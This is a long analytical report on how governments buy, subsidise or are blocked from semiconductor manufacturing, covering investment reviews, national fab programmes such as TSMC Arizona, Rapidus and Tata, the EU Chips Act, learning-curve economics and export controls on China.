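A state buyer can be kept out of an electricity grid even when it seeks only a minority stake. In 2018, the Chinese state company State Grid tried to buy 20% of 50Hertz, which runs the high-voltage grid in eastern Germany. At the time, German law let the government review only stakes of 25% or more. To keep State Grid out, Belgium's Elia, the majority owner, used its right to buy the shares first. When State Grid tried to buy another 20%, Elia used its right again and passed the shares to Germany's state development bank, KfW. Germany later lowered its review threshold for critical infrastructure to 10%.

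Governments can also undo a purchase after it closes. In 2021, Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab in Wales from 14% to 100%. In November 2022, the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the fab. Nexperia sold the fab to the American company Vishay for $177 million. The Dutch government later intervened in Nexperia itself.

A much smaller American case took a similar course. In 2024, HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, paid $2.9 million for the chip business of EMCORE, which made components for optical networks. Nobody had notified CFIUS. In January 2026, Trump ordered HieFo to give up the business.

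Abu Dhabi's largest failure in energy was a 2025 bid of almost $19 billion for the Australian gas producer Santos, led by XRG, the international arm of Abu Dhabi's national oil company. XRG's group spent months examining Santos's accounts, then withdrew in September without agreeing on terms or making a binding offer. The bid would have needed the Australian government's permission, but the government had not refused it.

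### What separates the two groups

| Target and year | Asset | Buyer | Share sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's fabs, 2009 | Chip factories | Abu Dhabi | Joint venture, later 100% | Completed |
| IBM's chip business, 2015 | Chip factories | Abu Dhabi | 100% | Completed |
| JSR, 2024 | Photoresist | Japan, at home | 100% | Completed |
| GE's nuclear steam turbines, 2024 | Power equipment | France | 100% | Completed |
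| Intel, 2025 | Chip factories | United States, at home | 9.9% | Completed |
| Aligned, 2025 | Data centres | Abu Dhabi and American investors | 100% | Agreed |
| Aixtron, 2016 | Chipmaking machines | China | 100% | American order, offer lapsed |
| Lattice, 2017 | Programmable chips | China, through an American firm | 100% | American order |
| 50Hertz, 2018 | Electricity grid | China | 20% | Elia and KfW bought the shares |
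| Newport, 2021 | Chip factory | China, through a Dutch firm | 100% | British order to sell |
| EMCORE, 2024 | Optical chips | China | 100% of the chip business | American order to sell |
| Santos, 2025 | Natural gas | Abu Dhabi | 100% | Buyer withdrew |

The buyer's nationality explains these outcomes better than the asset or the degree of control. Governments stopped every Chinese purchase in the table, including one for only a fifth of a grid company, while Abu Dhabi bought whole factories. The Malta fab was more advanced than the one in Newport, so if technology alone had decided the outcomes, Abu Dhabi should have had more trouble than Nexperia.

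The comparison is limited because it uses well-known cases, not a random sample, and so misses Chinese purchases that went through quietly. Abu Dhabi also bought its fabs before 2018, when Congress widened CFIUS's powers and chips became a larger part of the rivalry with China. A Gulf fund that tried to buy a comparable American chipmaker today could face much stricter conditions.

None of the completed foreign purchases involved a chokepoint like EUV lithography or a leader in advanced chipmaking. AMD and IBM sold businesses they no longer wanted. JSR is the closest to a chokepoint firm, but the buyer was its own government. Abu Dhabi's success is therefore good evidence that a friendly state can buy ordinary chip factories, but much weaker evidence that it could buy ASML or TSMC.

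### Bids that nobody made

Approval figures can look much too encouraging, because a state that expects a refusal may never bid and so leaves no record. Suppose 100 state investors each want to buy a company at a chokepoint. Lawyers correctly warn 90 of them that governments would refuse, and they give up. The other ten file with CFIUS, which clears nine. The recorded approval rate is 90%, but governments would have allowed only nine of the 100 purchases.

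Some actual attempts also stay secret. CFIUS does not confirm or deny that it has received a filing, and the law generally bars it from disclosing what companies submit. If a buyer and seller negotiate privately, file and then withdraw, the attempt may appear only as a withdrawal in the annual statistics.

However, expecting a refusal is not the only reason states don't bid. Some may find a company too expensive, prefer a small profitable stake, or have no use for a fab. No state has publicly bid for the whole of ASML, for example, but its price alone would deter almost any buyer, even if the Dutch government were willing to approve the sale.

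## National programmes to build chip factories

A state that cannot buy a leading chipmaker can pay one to build a fab on its territory, or it can back a new chipmaker and license the know-how. The United States, Japan, India and Germany have each tried at least one of these since 2020. Their suppliers agreed to take part and no foreign government blocked them, whereas export controls keep the newest chipmaking machines out of China. These programmes are therefore good evidence of how long a fab takes to build and whether a newcomer can learn to run one.

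### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC proposed a $12 billion fab in Phoenix in 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it announced a delay to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab still began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after TSMC proposed it. It uses N4, an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

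Yields at TSMC's Phoenix plant appear to be good. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, put them about four percentage points above those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure for early production, but large customers have since relied on the plant. Tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026 and that AMD has shipped millions of server processors from there. According to the article, the two numbers should not be added, because Apple's is a forecast for one year and AMD's counts processors already shipped.

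The American government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing. The award supported a plan for three fabs, which TSMC then expected to cost $65 billion, so the grants come to about a tenth of the cost:

6.6 / 65 ≈ 10%

Chipmakers could also claim a federal tax credit, initially 25% of qualifying investment. If nearly all of TSMC's spending qualified, the grants and the credit together would cover about a third of it.

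TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, but the later fabs are still only planned. Asked for a timetable in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company had no firm schedule and that the pace would depend on the market (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

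TSMC has finished the building for its second fab in Arizona and is installing machines. It expects to start making 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that this is slightly ahead of schedule, though that schedule was already later than the 2026 start TSMC was aiming for in 2022.

Arizona also gets each process well after Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona. It still makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). The third Arizona fab should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. The United States has bought a domestic supply of very good chips, including AI processors, but it depends on Taiwan for the newest ones.

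TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points in the early years and three to four later. On second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion, a reduction of two to three points is $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, or about $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion a year. The $6.6 billion grant would cover that for about one and a half to two years, although TSMC's margin estimate also includes its fabs in Japan and Germany.

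The Arizona subsidiary's own profits have been uneven. They fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (little more than $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Chen reported in DIGITIMES (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026) that the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits again by July 2026. With a gross margin of almost 68%, TSMC can easily absorb such swings, but a new company could not.

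It is hard to say how much the subsidies achieved. TSMC attributes its latest $100 billion of planned investment to demand from American customers, and President Trump has also pressed Taiwan to move production. Either might have led TSMC to expand without the grants. But public money seems to influence where it builds. According to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County. TSMC has an incentive to say this whether or not it is true, because it is negotiating for the tax cut.

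### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan got its first TSMC fab faster, partly because it asked for older technology. The fab, in Kumamoto, makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres. TSMC announced it in late 2021 and began volume production on schedule in December 2024. The Japanese government promised up to ¥476 billion. TSMC has described the fab's yield as very good but has not published a number.

The plant had customers from the beginning. Sony, which designs image sensors for cameras and phones, and Denso, which makes car parts, took minority stakes in it. TSMC said in July 2026 that it was increasing capacity there for image sensors, even though demand for many other older kinds of chip was "not that strong". A government that subsidised the same plant without a customer like Sony might have had trouble finding enough orders to fill it.

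The second Kumamoto fab will be much more advanced. In 2024 TSMC planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips there from 2027, and Japan promised up to ¥732 billion. TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips instead, with volume production due in 2028. The change delays production by about a year, but the fab will make chips suitable for AI accelerators. TSMC made this choice as the majority owner and operator, and it could presumably have chosen differently if demand for AI chips had been weaker.

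### Rapidus starts at the leading edge

Japan is also funding its own leading-edge chipmaker, Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 and plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. The government has provided ¥2.6 trillion (about $16 billion) so far, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Most of this supports research and development. The company's paid-in capital reached ¥425 billion in June, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). Private shareholders supplied only about ¥175 billion of that, about one-fifteenth of what the state has provided.

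Rapidus's process comes from IBM, which demonstrated a 2-nanometre chip in its laboratory in 2021. IBM can teach Rapidus how the transistor works, but it gave up its fabs in 2015 and has no recent experience of mass-producing chips.

Rapidus has shown that it can obtain and install the equipment. According to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), it had EUV lithography running and had made a 2-nanometre prototype by July 2026. It produced its first working test transistors in July 2025, less than three years after the company was founded.

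The next step was to make working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Engineers use SRAM to test a new process because its regular pattern makes defects easy to find. Each cell stores one bit and needs six transistors, plus all the wiring between them. A block of 256 kilobytes, which is small by the standards of a modern processor, contains

256 × 1,024 × 8 × 6 ≈ 12.6 million transistors

If one transistor in a million failed, the block would have about 13 faults, so a fab can make excellent individual transistors and still be far from making a usable chip.

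Rapidus missed its target of demonstrating working SRAM by the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources and leaves open whether single cells fail or only larger blocks. Schilling's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung* reports that particles have also contaminated Rapidus's clean room. An experienced operator would probably recognise such contamination sooner.

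TSMC reported in July 2026 that its next process, A14, had reached a yield of almost 90% on a 256-megabit SRAM, which contains about 1.6 billion transistors. It plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028. Rapidus wants to start volume production of its own process by March 2028, but reportedly had no working SRAM in November 2026.

Rapidus says it is on track. Its target used to be 2027, which most people took to mean the calendar year, but it now specifies the second half of Japan's 2027 fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2028. Wei said in July that a new process takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. Rapidus has allowed itself about five and a half years from its founding, and in that time it also has to hire a workforce and build a fab. Wei runs the market leader and benefits if customers believe newcomers cannot catch up, but the SRAM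 reports suggest he is right about the difficulty.

Rapidus also needs customers. In July it had about 60 potential customers, but none had firmly committed to buying in volume. In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips. An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that if the customer moved its orders from TSMC to Rapidus and the chips failed, TSMC might not take it back (*Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

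The shortage of chips should help Rapidus. Wei told the audience at the December ceremony in Phoenix that he had no more wafers to share. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects Rapidus to find customers among companies that are too small or too low on TSMC's list to get capacity. These companies may risk using a new supplier, but many small orders are harder to serve than a few large ones because each design needs its own preparation and tests.

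### India begins with older chips

India started more modestly. Tata Electronics, part of the Tata conglomerate, is building a fab in Dholera, Gujarat, for ₹91,526 crore (about $11 billion). The central government pays half the cost of the fabs it approves, and Gujarat adds more. Powerchip, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, supplies the manufacturing processes and helps train the staff.

An earlier Indian plan had failed at the licensing stage. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, withdrew in 2023 from a $19.5 billion chip venture with the mining company Vedanta. The two companies had money and a promise of subsidies but struggled to find an established chipmaker that would license its technology. Powerchip probably risks little by licensing its own, because its processes are old and many competitors already have similar ones. TSMC would risk much more by licensing its most advanced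 processes.

The Dholera fab is designed to process 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres and above. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* reports that it was originally due to operate by the end of 2026. It is still under construction, and the government now expects commercial production in mid-2028, about a year and a half late. The fab will also start with 90-nanometre chips, which use a process from the early 2000s, according to Hsiao's *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (2026). Tata's chief executive said in September that the plant was on track to meet its commitments to the government, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (2026), but this can only be true if the government has accepted later dates.

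Tata had not installed any machines by November 2026, so it had no yield to report. It needs more than 5,000 engineers and technicians for the fab and a packaging plant in Assam. It has hired experts from 14 or 15 countries and sends young engineers to Taiwan for three to six months, according to Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab*. About 300 graduates were training at Powerchip's fab in September. They can learn how a working fab operates, but they will still have to start up new machines in a new building.

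Tata's own figures give an idea of the economics. It expects the fab to cost $500 million a year to run. At full capacity the fab would process 600,000 wafers a year, so running it would cost about $830 per wafer. Spreading the $11 billion over ten years (an assumption) adds $1,830:

$500 million / 600,000 + $1.1 billion / 600,000 ≈ $2,670

If governments pay half the construction cost, Tata's cost falls to about $1,750 per wafer. But if the fab runs half empty and its running costs stay the same, that doubles to $3,500, more than the cost per wafer at a full fab with no subsidy. Customers are therefore at least as important to Tata as the grant. India's technology minister said in September that buyers had already booked much of the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). He did not name them. One likely customer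 is Nexperia, which is preparing to have Tata make its power transistors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026).

India has had quicker results with packaging. Five of the 12 projects in the first phase of its national programme were in commercial production by September 2026, all of them packaging plants. They enclose and test chips made elsewhere. This work is easier than making chips, and most of it is much simpler than the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. The second phase includes a roadmap to 3 and 2 nanometres, but Tata has not yet made a 90-nanometre chip.

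### Magdeburg, where the operator changed its mind

Germany offered subsidies to Intel, an experienced chipmaker, but got no factory. In 2022 Intel announced two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg, with production to begin in 2027. A year later the project's planned cost had risen from €17 billion to more than €30 billion, and the German government agreed to raise its contribution to €9.9 billion, or about a third. This is similar to the highest estimate of public support for TSMC in Arizona.

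Intel postponed the project by about two years in September 2024, when it was losing money. In July 2025 it cancelled the project, along with a packaging plant in Poland. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Germany lost time but little money, because it had not yet paid out the grant.

When Intel cancelled the project, it had no large outside customer for the chips, and a grant for a third of the construction cost does not bring in orders. The cancellation had little to do with Germany, since Intel already ran fabs in Ireland and the German government had given its permission and promised the money. By 2026 AI work had strengthened demand for Intel's processors, so the Magdeburg fabs might have opened during a shortage if the company had continued. A government that can take such a long view cannot easily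 make a private operator do the same.

| Programme | Public money | Source of technology | Planned start | Actual or current date | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Up to $6.6 billion in grants for three fabs, plus tax credits | TSMC | 2024 | Late 2024 | Apple, AMD and others |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | Up to ¥476 billion | TSMC | End of 2024 | December 2024 | Sony, Denso |
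| Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion so far | IBM | 2027 | By March 2028 | No volume customer by July 2026 |
| Tata, Dholera | At least half the cost | Powerchip | End of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Much capacity booked, few names |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €9.9 billion offered | Intel | 2027 | Cancelled | No large outside customer |

The only fabs in production in this small group belong to TSMC, which brought its own process, staff and customers. The table does not show how much each of the three contributed. Magdeburg suggests that experience is not enough without customers. Rapidus has neither a manufacturing record nor committed customers, so it would be the most informative exception if it reached production.

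### The EU's 20% target

Magdeburg mattered to the whole European Union, which adopted its own Chips Act in 2023. The EU measures the Act's success by a target of making 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, by value, by 2030. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), a report by the independent European Court of Auditors, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach this target.

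The auditors compared the act with a 2013 strategy, traced the funding, and checked a sample of funded projects against the EU's aims. They also interviewed national authorities, research organisations and 14 companies that received large sums. Their forecast that the EU's share of the global chip value chain will reach only 11.7% in 2030 comes from a study for the European Commission. Euronews (2025) reported that the share was 9.8% in 2022.

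They found that the target was badly constructed. The Commission wanted to double the EU's 2020 share of 10%, but that figure measured the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU across the whole value chain, not production of cutting-edge chips, which the EU defines as those below 5 nanometres. In 2020 the EU could make nothing below 22 nanometres, so its starting share of cutting-edge production was zero. The 11.7% forecast also covers the whole value chain. It is good evidence that the EU's position will improve slowly, but a poor estimate of its future share of advanced chips, which could be much lower.

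The money is small for such an ambition. The act was supposed to mobilise at least €86 billion by 2030, of which the Commission controls only about €4.5 billion. Member states and companies decide on the rest. The largest chipmakers budgeted about €405 billion for investment in just the four years from 2020 to 2023. An ASML paper from 2022, which the auditors cite, estimated that Europe would need $264 billion of investment to reach 20%, and $66 billion just to keep a share of 8%. Europe also receives little of the investment that companies have planned. An industry forecast for 2024 to 2032 puts it at €147 billion out of €2,162 billion worldwide:

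147 / 2,162 ≈ 7%

A region that receives 7% of new investment is unlikely to end up with 20% of output. European chip capacity rose by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but the EU's share fell because other regions grew faster.

Few suitable projects exist. The auditors counted 13 existing or possible projects for new kinds of factory, and four had approval for state aid. Only two of the 13 would make chips below 5 nanometres, and the company behind both had put them on hold. The auditors do not name the company, but the description fits Intel's factories in Magdeburg. Because a chip factory takes four to five years to build, a replacement approved in 2025 might not produce chips until 2030.

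The auditors also doubted that Europe needed these chips most. Car factories stopped during the pandemic for lack of older chips, and a survey of European companies found that they mainly wanted chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. TSMC's fab in Dresden, to which Germany is contributing up to €5 billion, fits that demand better. It will make chips for cars and industry from around 2027, so it would do little for a government that wants to secure AI accelerators.

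The auditors told the Commission to carry out an "urgent reality check" and to start preparing a new strategy by 2026. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a second Chips Act, and the Commission included a proposal in its 2026 work programme. The declaration focuses less on market share and more on making Europe indispensable to others, much as Japan's economy ministry does. That aim suits the EU better because ASML and Zeiss are already based there.

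### Why the Gulf has no leading-edge fab

The Gulf states have more money available than most of these governments, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted a fab. Around 2010, soon after buying AMD's factories, Abu Dhabi announced plans for a GlobalFoundries fab in the emirate. It never built one, even though it controlled GlobalFoundries.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip factories, power and data centres, and had met Emirati officials. He wanted investors to pay for dozens of fabs that TSMC and others would run. $7 trillion would cover 113 years of TSMC's investment at its 2026 rate of about $62 billion a year. The New York Times later reported that TSMC's managers considered the plan absurd, because building even a few extra fabs was already a large risk. Nobody raised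 the money, and OpenAI soon moved on to data centres.

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building large fab complexes in the Emirates, with Emirati funding, at a possible cost of more than $100 billion. One difficulty was that chipmaking needs extremely pure water, and most of the Emirates' water comes from desalination and would need extra purification. The country also had too few engineers, and American officials worried that advanced chips made there could reach China. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that TSMC was again considering a plant in the Emirates and had discussed it with the American government and Abu Dhabi's MGX.

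These talks have not produced a leading-edge fab. In July 2026 TSMC listed three new 3-nanometre fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and promised 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, but did not mention the Gulf. Saudi Arabia has concentrated on chip design, an easier part of the industry. Its National Semiconductor Hub, launched in 2024, tries to attract companies that design chips and have them made elsewhere.

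Water is probably the easiest problem to solve with money. Engineers are harder to get. TSMC struggled to find enough of them even in the United States, though high salaries and a willing operator could bring several thousand people to Abu Dhabi. An American licence would depend on politics. The biggest obstacle may be that TSMC has little reason to go. Its American customers want chips from Arizona, Washington can threaten tariffs, and Japan offers suppliers and a trained workforce. The Gulf offers mostly capital, but TSMC already had $110 billion in cash and securities in June 2026.

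A Gulf state could instead pay for the building and lease it to TSMC. A similar arrangement may emerge in Texas, where TSMC was talking to Elon Musk about the Terafab site and might rent part of it, as Wei confirmed in October, according to The Korea Times. Leasing would suit a chipmaker that wants to expand quickly and run its own fab. TSMC would control production even though the state owned the building.

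### How costs fall with experience

These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to know what caused each result. Economists have looked for more general patterns in data on many companies. Most of this work starts from the learning curve, which relates the cost of a chip to the total number the manufacturer has made so far:

C(x) = C₁ × x⁻ᵇ

C₁ is the cost of the first batch, x is total output to date, measured in batches, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, each doubling multiplies it by 0.8, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.32. After three doublings, the cost is

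0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51% of its initial level. Much of the saving comes from yield. When engineers raise the share of working chips from 40% to 80%, each good chip costs half as much, because the wafer costs the same.

| Total output so far | Doublings | Cost, as a share of the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 0 | 100% |
| 2 batches | 1 | 80% |
| 4 batches | 2 | 64% |
| 8 batches | 3 | 51% |
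| 16 batches | 4 | 41% |
| 32 batches | 5 | 33% |

A newcomer that has made one batch would therefore have three times the costs of a rival that has made 32. This gap is the classic argument for a temporary subsidy, in which the state covers the new company's losses until it has made enough chips to compete.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested how strong this effect was in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on companies' output of seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They had no cost records, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which each company chooses its output in response to its rivals' output. They then estimated how a company's costs fell as its own output grew and as other companies' output grew.

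Learning rates averaged 20%, as in the example above. Companies also learned from one another. An extra chip made by another company reduced a manufacturer's costs about a third as much as an extra chip of its own, whether the other company was in the same country or abroad. Japanese companies learned no faster than the rest.

A newcomer can cut its costs much faster if it also learns from other companies' production. Suppose three established companies have each made ten batches of chips and Norland's new fab has made one. If each company learned only from its own output, Norland's costs would be about 2.1 times those of its rivals. If a batch made by another company counts for a third as much as one of its own, Norland has the equivalent of 11 batches of experience (1 + 30/3) and each rival has 17 (10 + 21/3), so Norland's costs are only about 15% higher.

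That result depends on being able to use what others know, and Irwin and Klenow studied only companies that already sold chips. A company that spent billions and never produced a working memory chip would not appear in their data. Their estimates therefore apply to Norland after it has begun production, and they may greatly understate the difficulty of reaching production, as Rapidus is now trying to do.

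Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of the seven generations. This is encouraging for a company like Rapidus, which skipped all the earlier generations, but less so for a government that hopes to subsidise one generation and then stop. But memory chips from the 1980s may be a poor guide, because a modern processor fab reuses many of its machines and methods from one process to the next. TSMC, for example, converts 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

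### Learning across borders

In a newer study, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and colleagues looked at contract chipmaking, which is closer to what these governments want. They reviewed the industry's history, used software to identify and classify government support in policy documents, and estimated a model of chipmakers' costs and competition.

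Goldberg and colleagues found that governments had supported the chip industry nearly everywhere, mostly with subsidies. China spent heavily, but not unusually so for the size of its market. In their model, costs fell with experience by less than people commonly believe, and much of the learning spread across borders. They call their estimates preliminary and had not yet used the model to calculate how more or less government money would change output and prices.

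Their explanation of how knowledge crosses borders fits the national programmes well. Chipmakers build plants abroad, license their processes and work with foreign research institutes. Companies that design chips without making them also carry knowledge between the fabs they use. Companies choose to share knowledge in these ways, so they can also withhold their newest processes, and governments can forbid them to share. The 15% cost gap in the Norland example is calculated on the assumption that neither happens.

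Both the statistics and the case studies show the value of an experienced operator. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learns three times as much from its own chips as from another company's, and Goldberg and colleagues found that much of what it learns from others comes through partnerships. TSMC brought its experience to Arizona and Kumamoto and was producing on time at both sites. Tata gets some experience from Powerchip, for an old process. Rapidus gets research from IBM, which does not make chips in volume, and Rapidus reportedly fell short in its first hard manufacturing test.

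The sources differ on whether subsidies are worth the money. TSMC's Arizona fab looks like a success because it received government grants, opened and found customers for its chips. But nobody can observe what TSMC would have done without the grants, and the European auditors warn of "deadweight", meaning public money for projects that companies would have carried out anyway. The statistical studies raise a further doubt, because if knowledge crosses borders as easily as it moves within a country, a state that subsidises learning also helps its foreign competitors. That would benefit the world's supply of chips but make subsidies less useful to a government trying to get ahead of other countries.

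The speed of learning matters even more to the cost of a subsidy. Suppose Norland's first batch costs 100 per chip and the world price is 60. With a learning rate of 20%, Norland's cost falls to 60 once it has made about five batches. With a rate of 10%, Norland needs 29 batches. The state would have to cover losses on almost six times as many batches, and the world price would probably fall in the meantime because Norland's rivals would be learning too.

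Such a fab could still be worth having if the aim is security of supply. Norland might accept paying 70 for a chip that costs 60 abroad, much as countries keep oil stockpiles that lose money in most years. It would have to weigh the extra cost, about 17%, against the chance of a shortage and the damage one would do. The case is stronger for a fab like TSMC's in Kumamoto, which supplies chips that local factories use every day, than for one that still has to find customers.

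## What happened to states cut off from equipment

TSMC, Rapidus and Tata could all order the machines they needed. Chinese chipmakers have had far more state money than Rapidus or Tata, but ASML has been unable to sell them an EUV machine since 2019 because the Dutch government will not license the export. Such controls come close to a natural experiment because they barred China from importing certain equipment but left its money, engineers and customers much as they were.

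### How a control reaches a foreign machine

An export control usually restricts the sale of listed products, defined by what they can do, to certain destinations. The United States also keeps an Entity List of companies whose suppliers need a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The same system covers AI accelerators, so buyers in the Gulf need American licences too.

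American law also applies to many products made abroad, in two ways. First, a foreign product falls under American rules if American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25%. A Dutch machine that costs €80 million and contains €4 million of American parts has a share of 5%, which is below the usual threshold. But for some chipmaking machines the threshold is zero, so a single American part brings them under American rules.

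The second way is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software even if they contain no American parts. Few advanced chipmaking machines fall outside both rules. ASML's EUV light sources, for example, come from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013.

The American government exempts the Netherlands and Japan from some of these rules because they have similar controls. In 2023, the Dutch extended theirs from EUV to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list. But the Dutch rules still allow many Chinese fabs to buy an older immersion machine, the NXT:1980Di, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and the machine can make 7-nanometre chips.

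Export controls also leave a gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. These fabs can therefore still get some of the servicing they need, even where they can no longer buy new machines.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would close much of both gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would prohibit exports of immersion machines to anyone in China. It would also name five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Their suppliers would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and technical support, and the rule would automatically cover any new subsidiaries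 the five companies create.

The bill gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks fail, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The administration can relax most of today's controls on its own, but it could not repeal a law.

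As of early December 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, but it is not yet law. Congress has a few weeks to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on 25 November that his government was working to stop the export bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government considers such reach unacceptable between partners. The European Commission also opposes the bill.

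The servicing clause matters to any state that buys a fab. Chinese companies bought their immersion machines legally, but a law passed years later in a third country could leave them without spare parts.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

China's main vehicle for chip investment is a series of national funds known as the Big Fund. The first raised about ¥139 billion in 2014, the second ¥204 billion in 2019 and the third ¥344 billion in 2024. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives the third as $47.5 billion. Together they come to

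139 + 204 + 344 = ¥687 billion

or a little under $100 billion, about 1.6 years of TSMC's investment at its 2026 rate. This understates Chinese support, because it leaves out provincial governments, tax breaks and cheap loans. But it also counts money the funds raised, which they may not have spent.

SMIC has used some of the industry's DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips. The Rayleigh criterion explains why this is hard. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35, so with a very low k₁ of 0.27 the smallest feature it can print is

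0.27 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 39 nanometres

A standard EUV machine reaches 13. To get finer patterns, SMIC splits one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, slightly offset. This technique, called multipatterning, needs more machine time, and every extra step can ruin chips. If a process with a yield of 80% gained 35 steps that each spoiled 2% of the chips (invented figures), the yield would fall to

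0.8 × 0.98³⁵ ≈ 39%

That is close to what people in the industry report. They put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Each good chip therefore costs at least twice as much, before counting the extra machine time. SMIC does not publish its yields.

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI accelerators, has adapted its chips to these yields. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that each processor die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) in its Ascend 950 measures about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the 910C. In a common model of defects,

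Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If the larger die had a yield of 40%, D would be about 0.14 per square centimetre, and the smaller die would have a yield of 58%. Huawei would get more working dies from each wafer but less computing power from each die.

Estimates of China's advanced chip production vary widely. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 capacity would equal three phases of a typical leading-edge fab, but at half the usual yield it would produce only as much as one and a half. Tom's Hardware, citing an analysis by the American think tank CFR, reported that Huawei was expected to produce only 200,000 to 300,000 high-end AI chips in 2025.

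These two estimates are hard to reconcile if processors are the only limit. Suppose SMIC gave Huawei 5,000 wafers a month, each with room for about 80 of the larger dies. At a yield of 40%, that would be

5,000 × 80 × 0.4 = 160,000 dies a month

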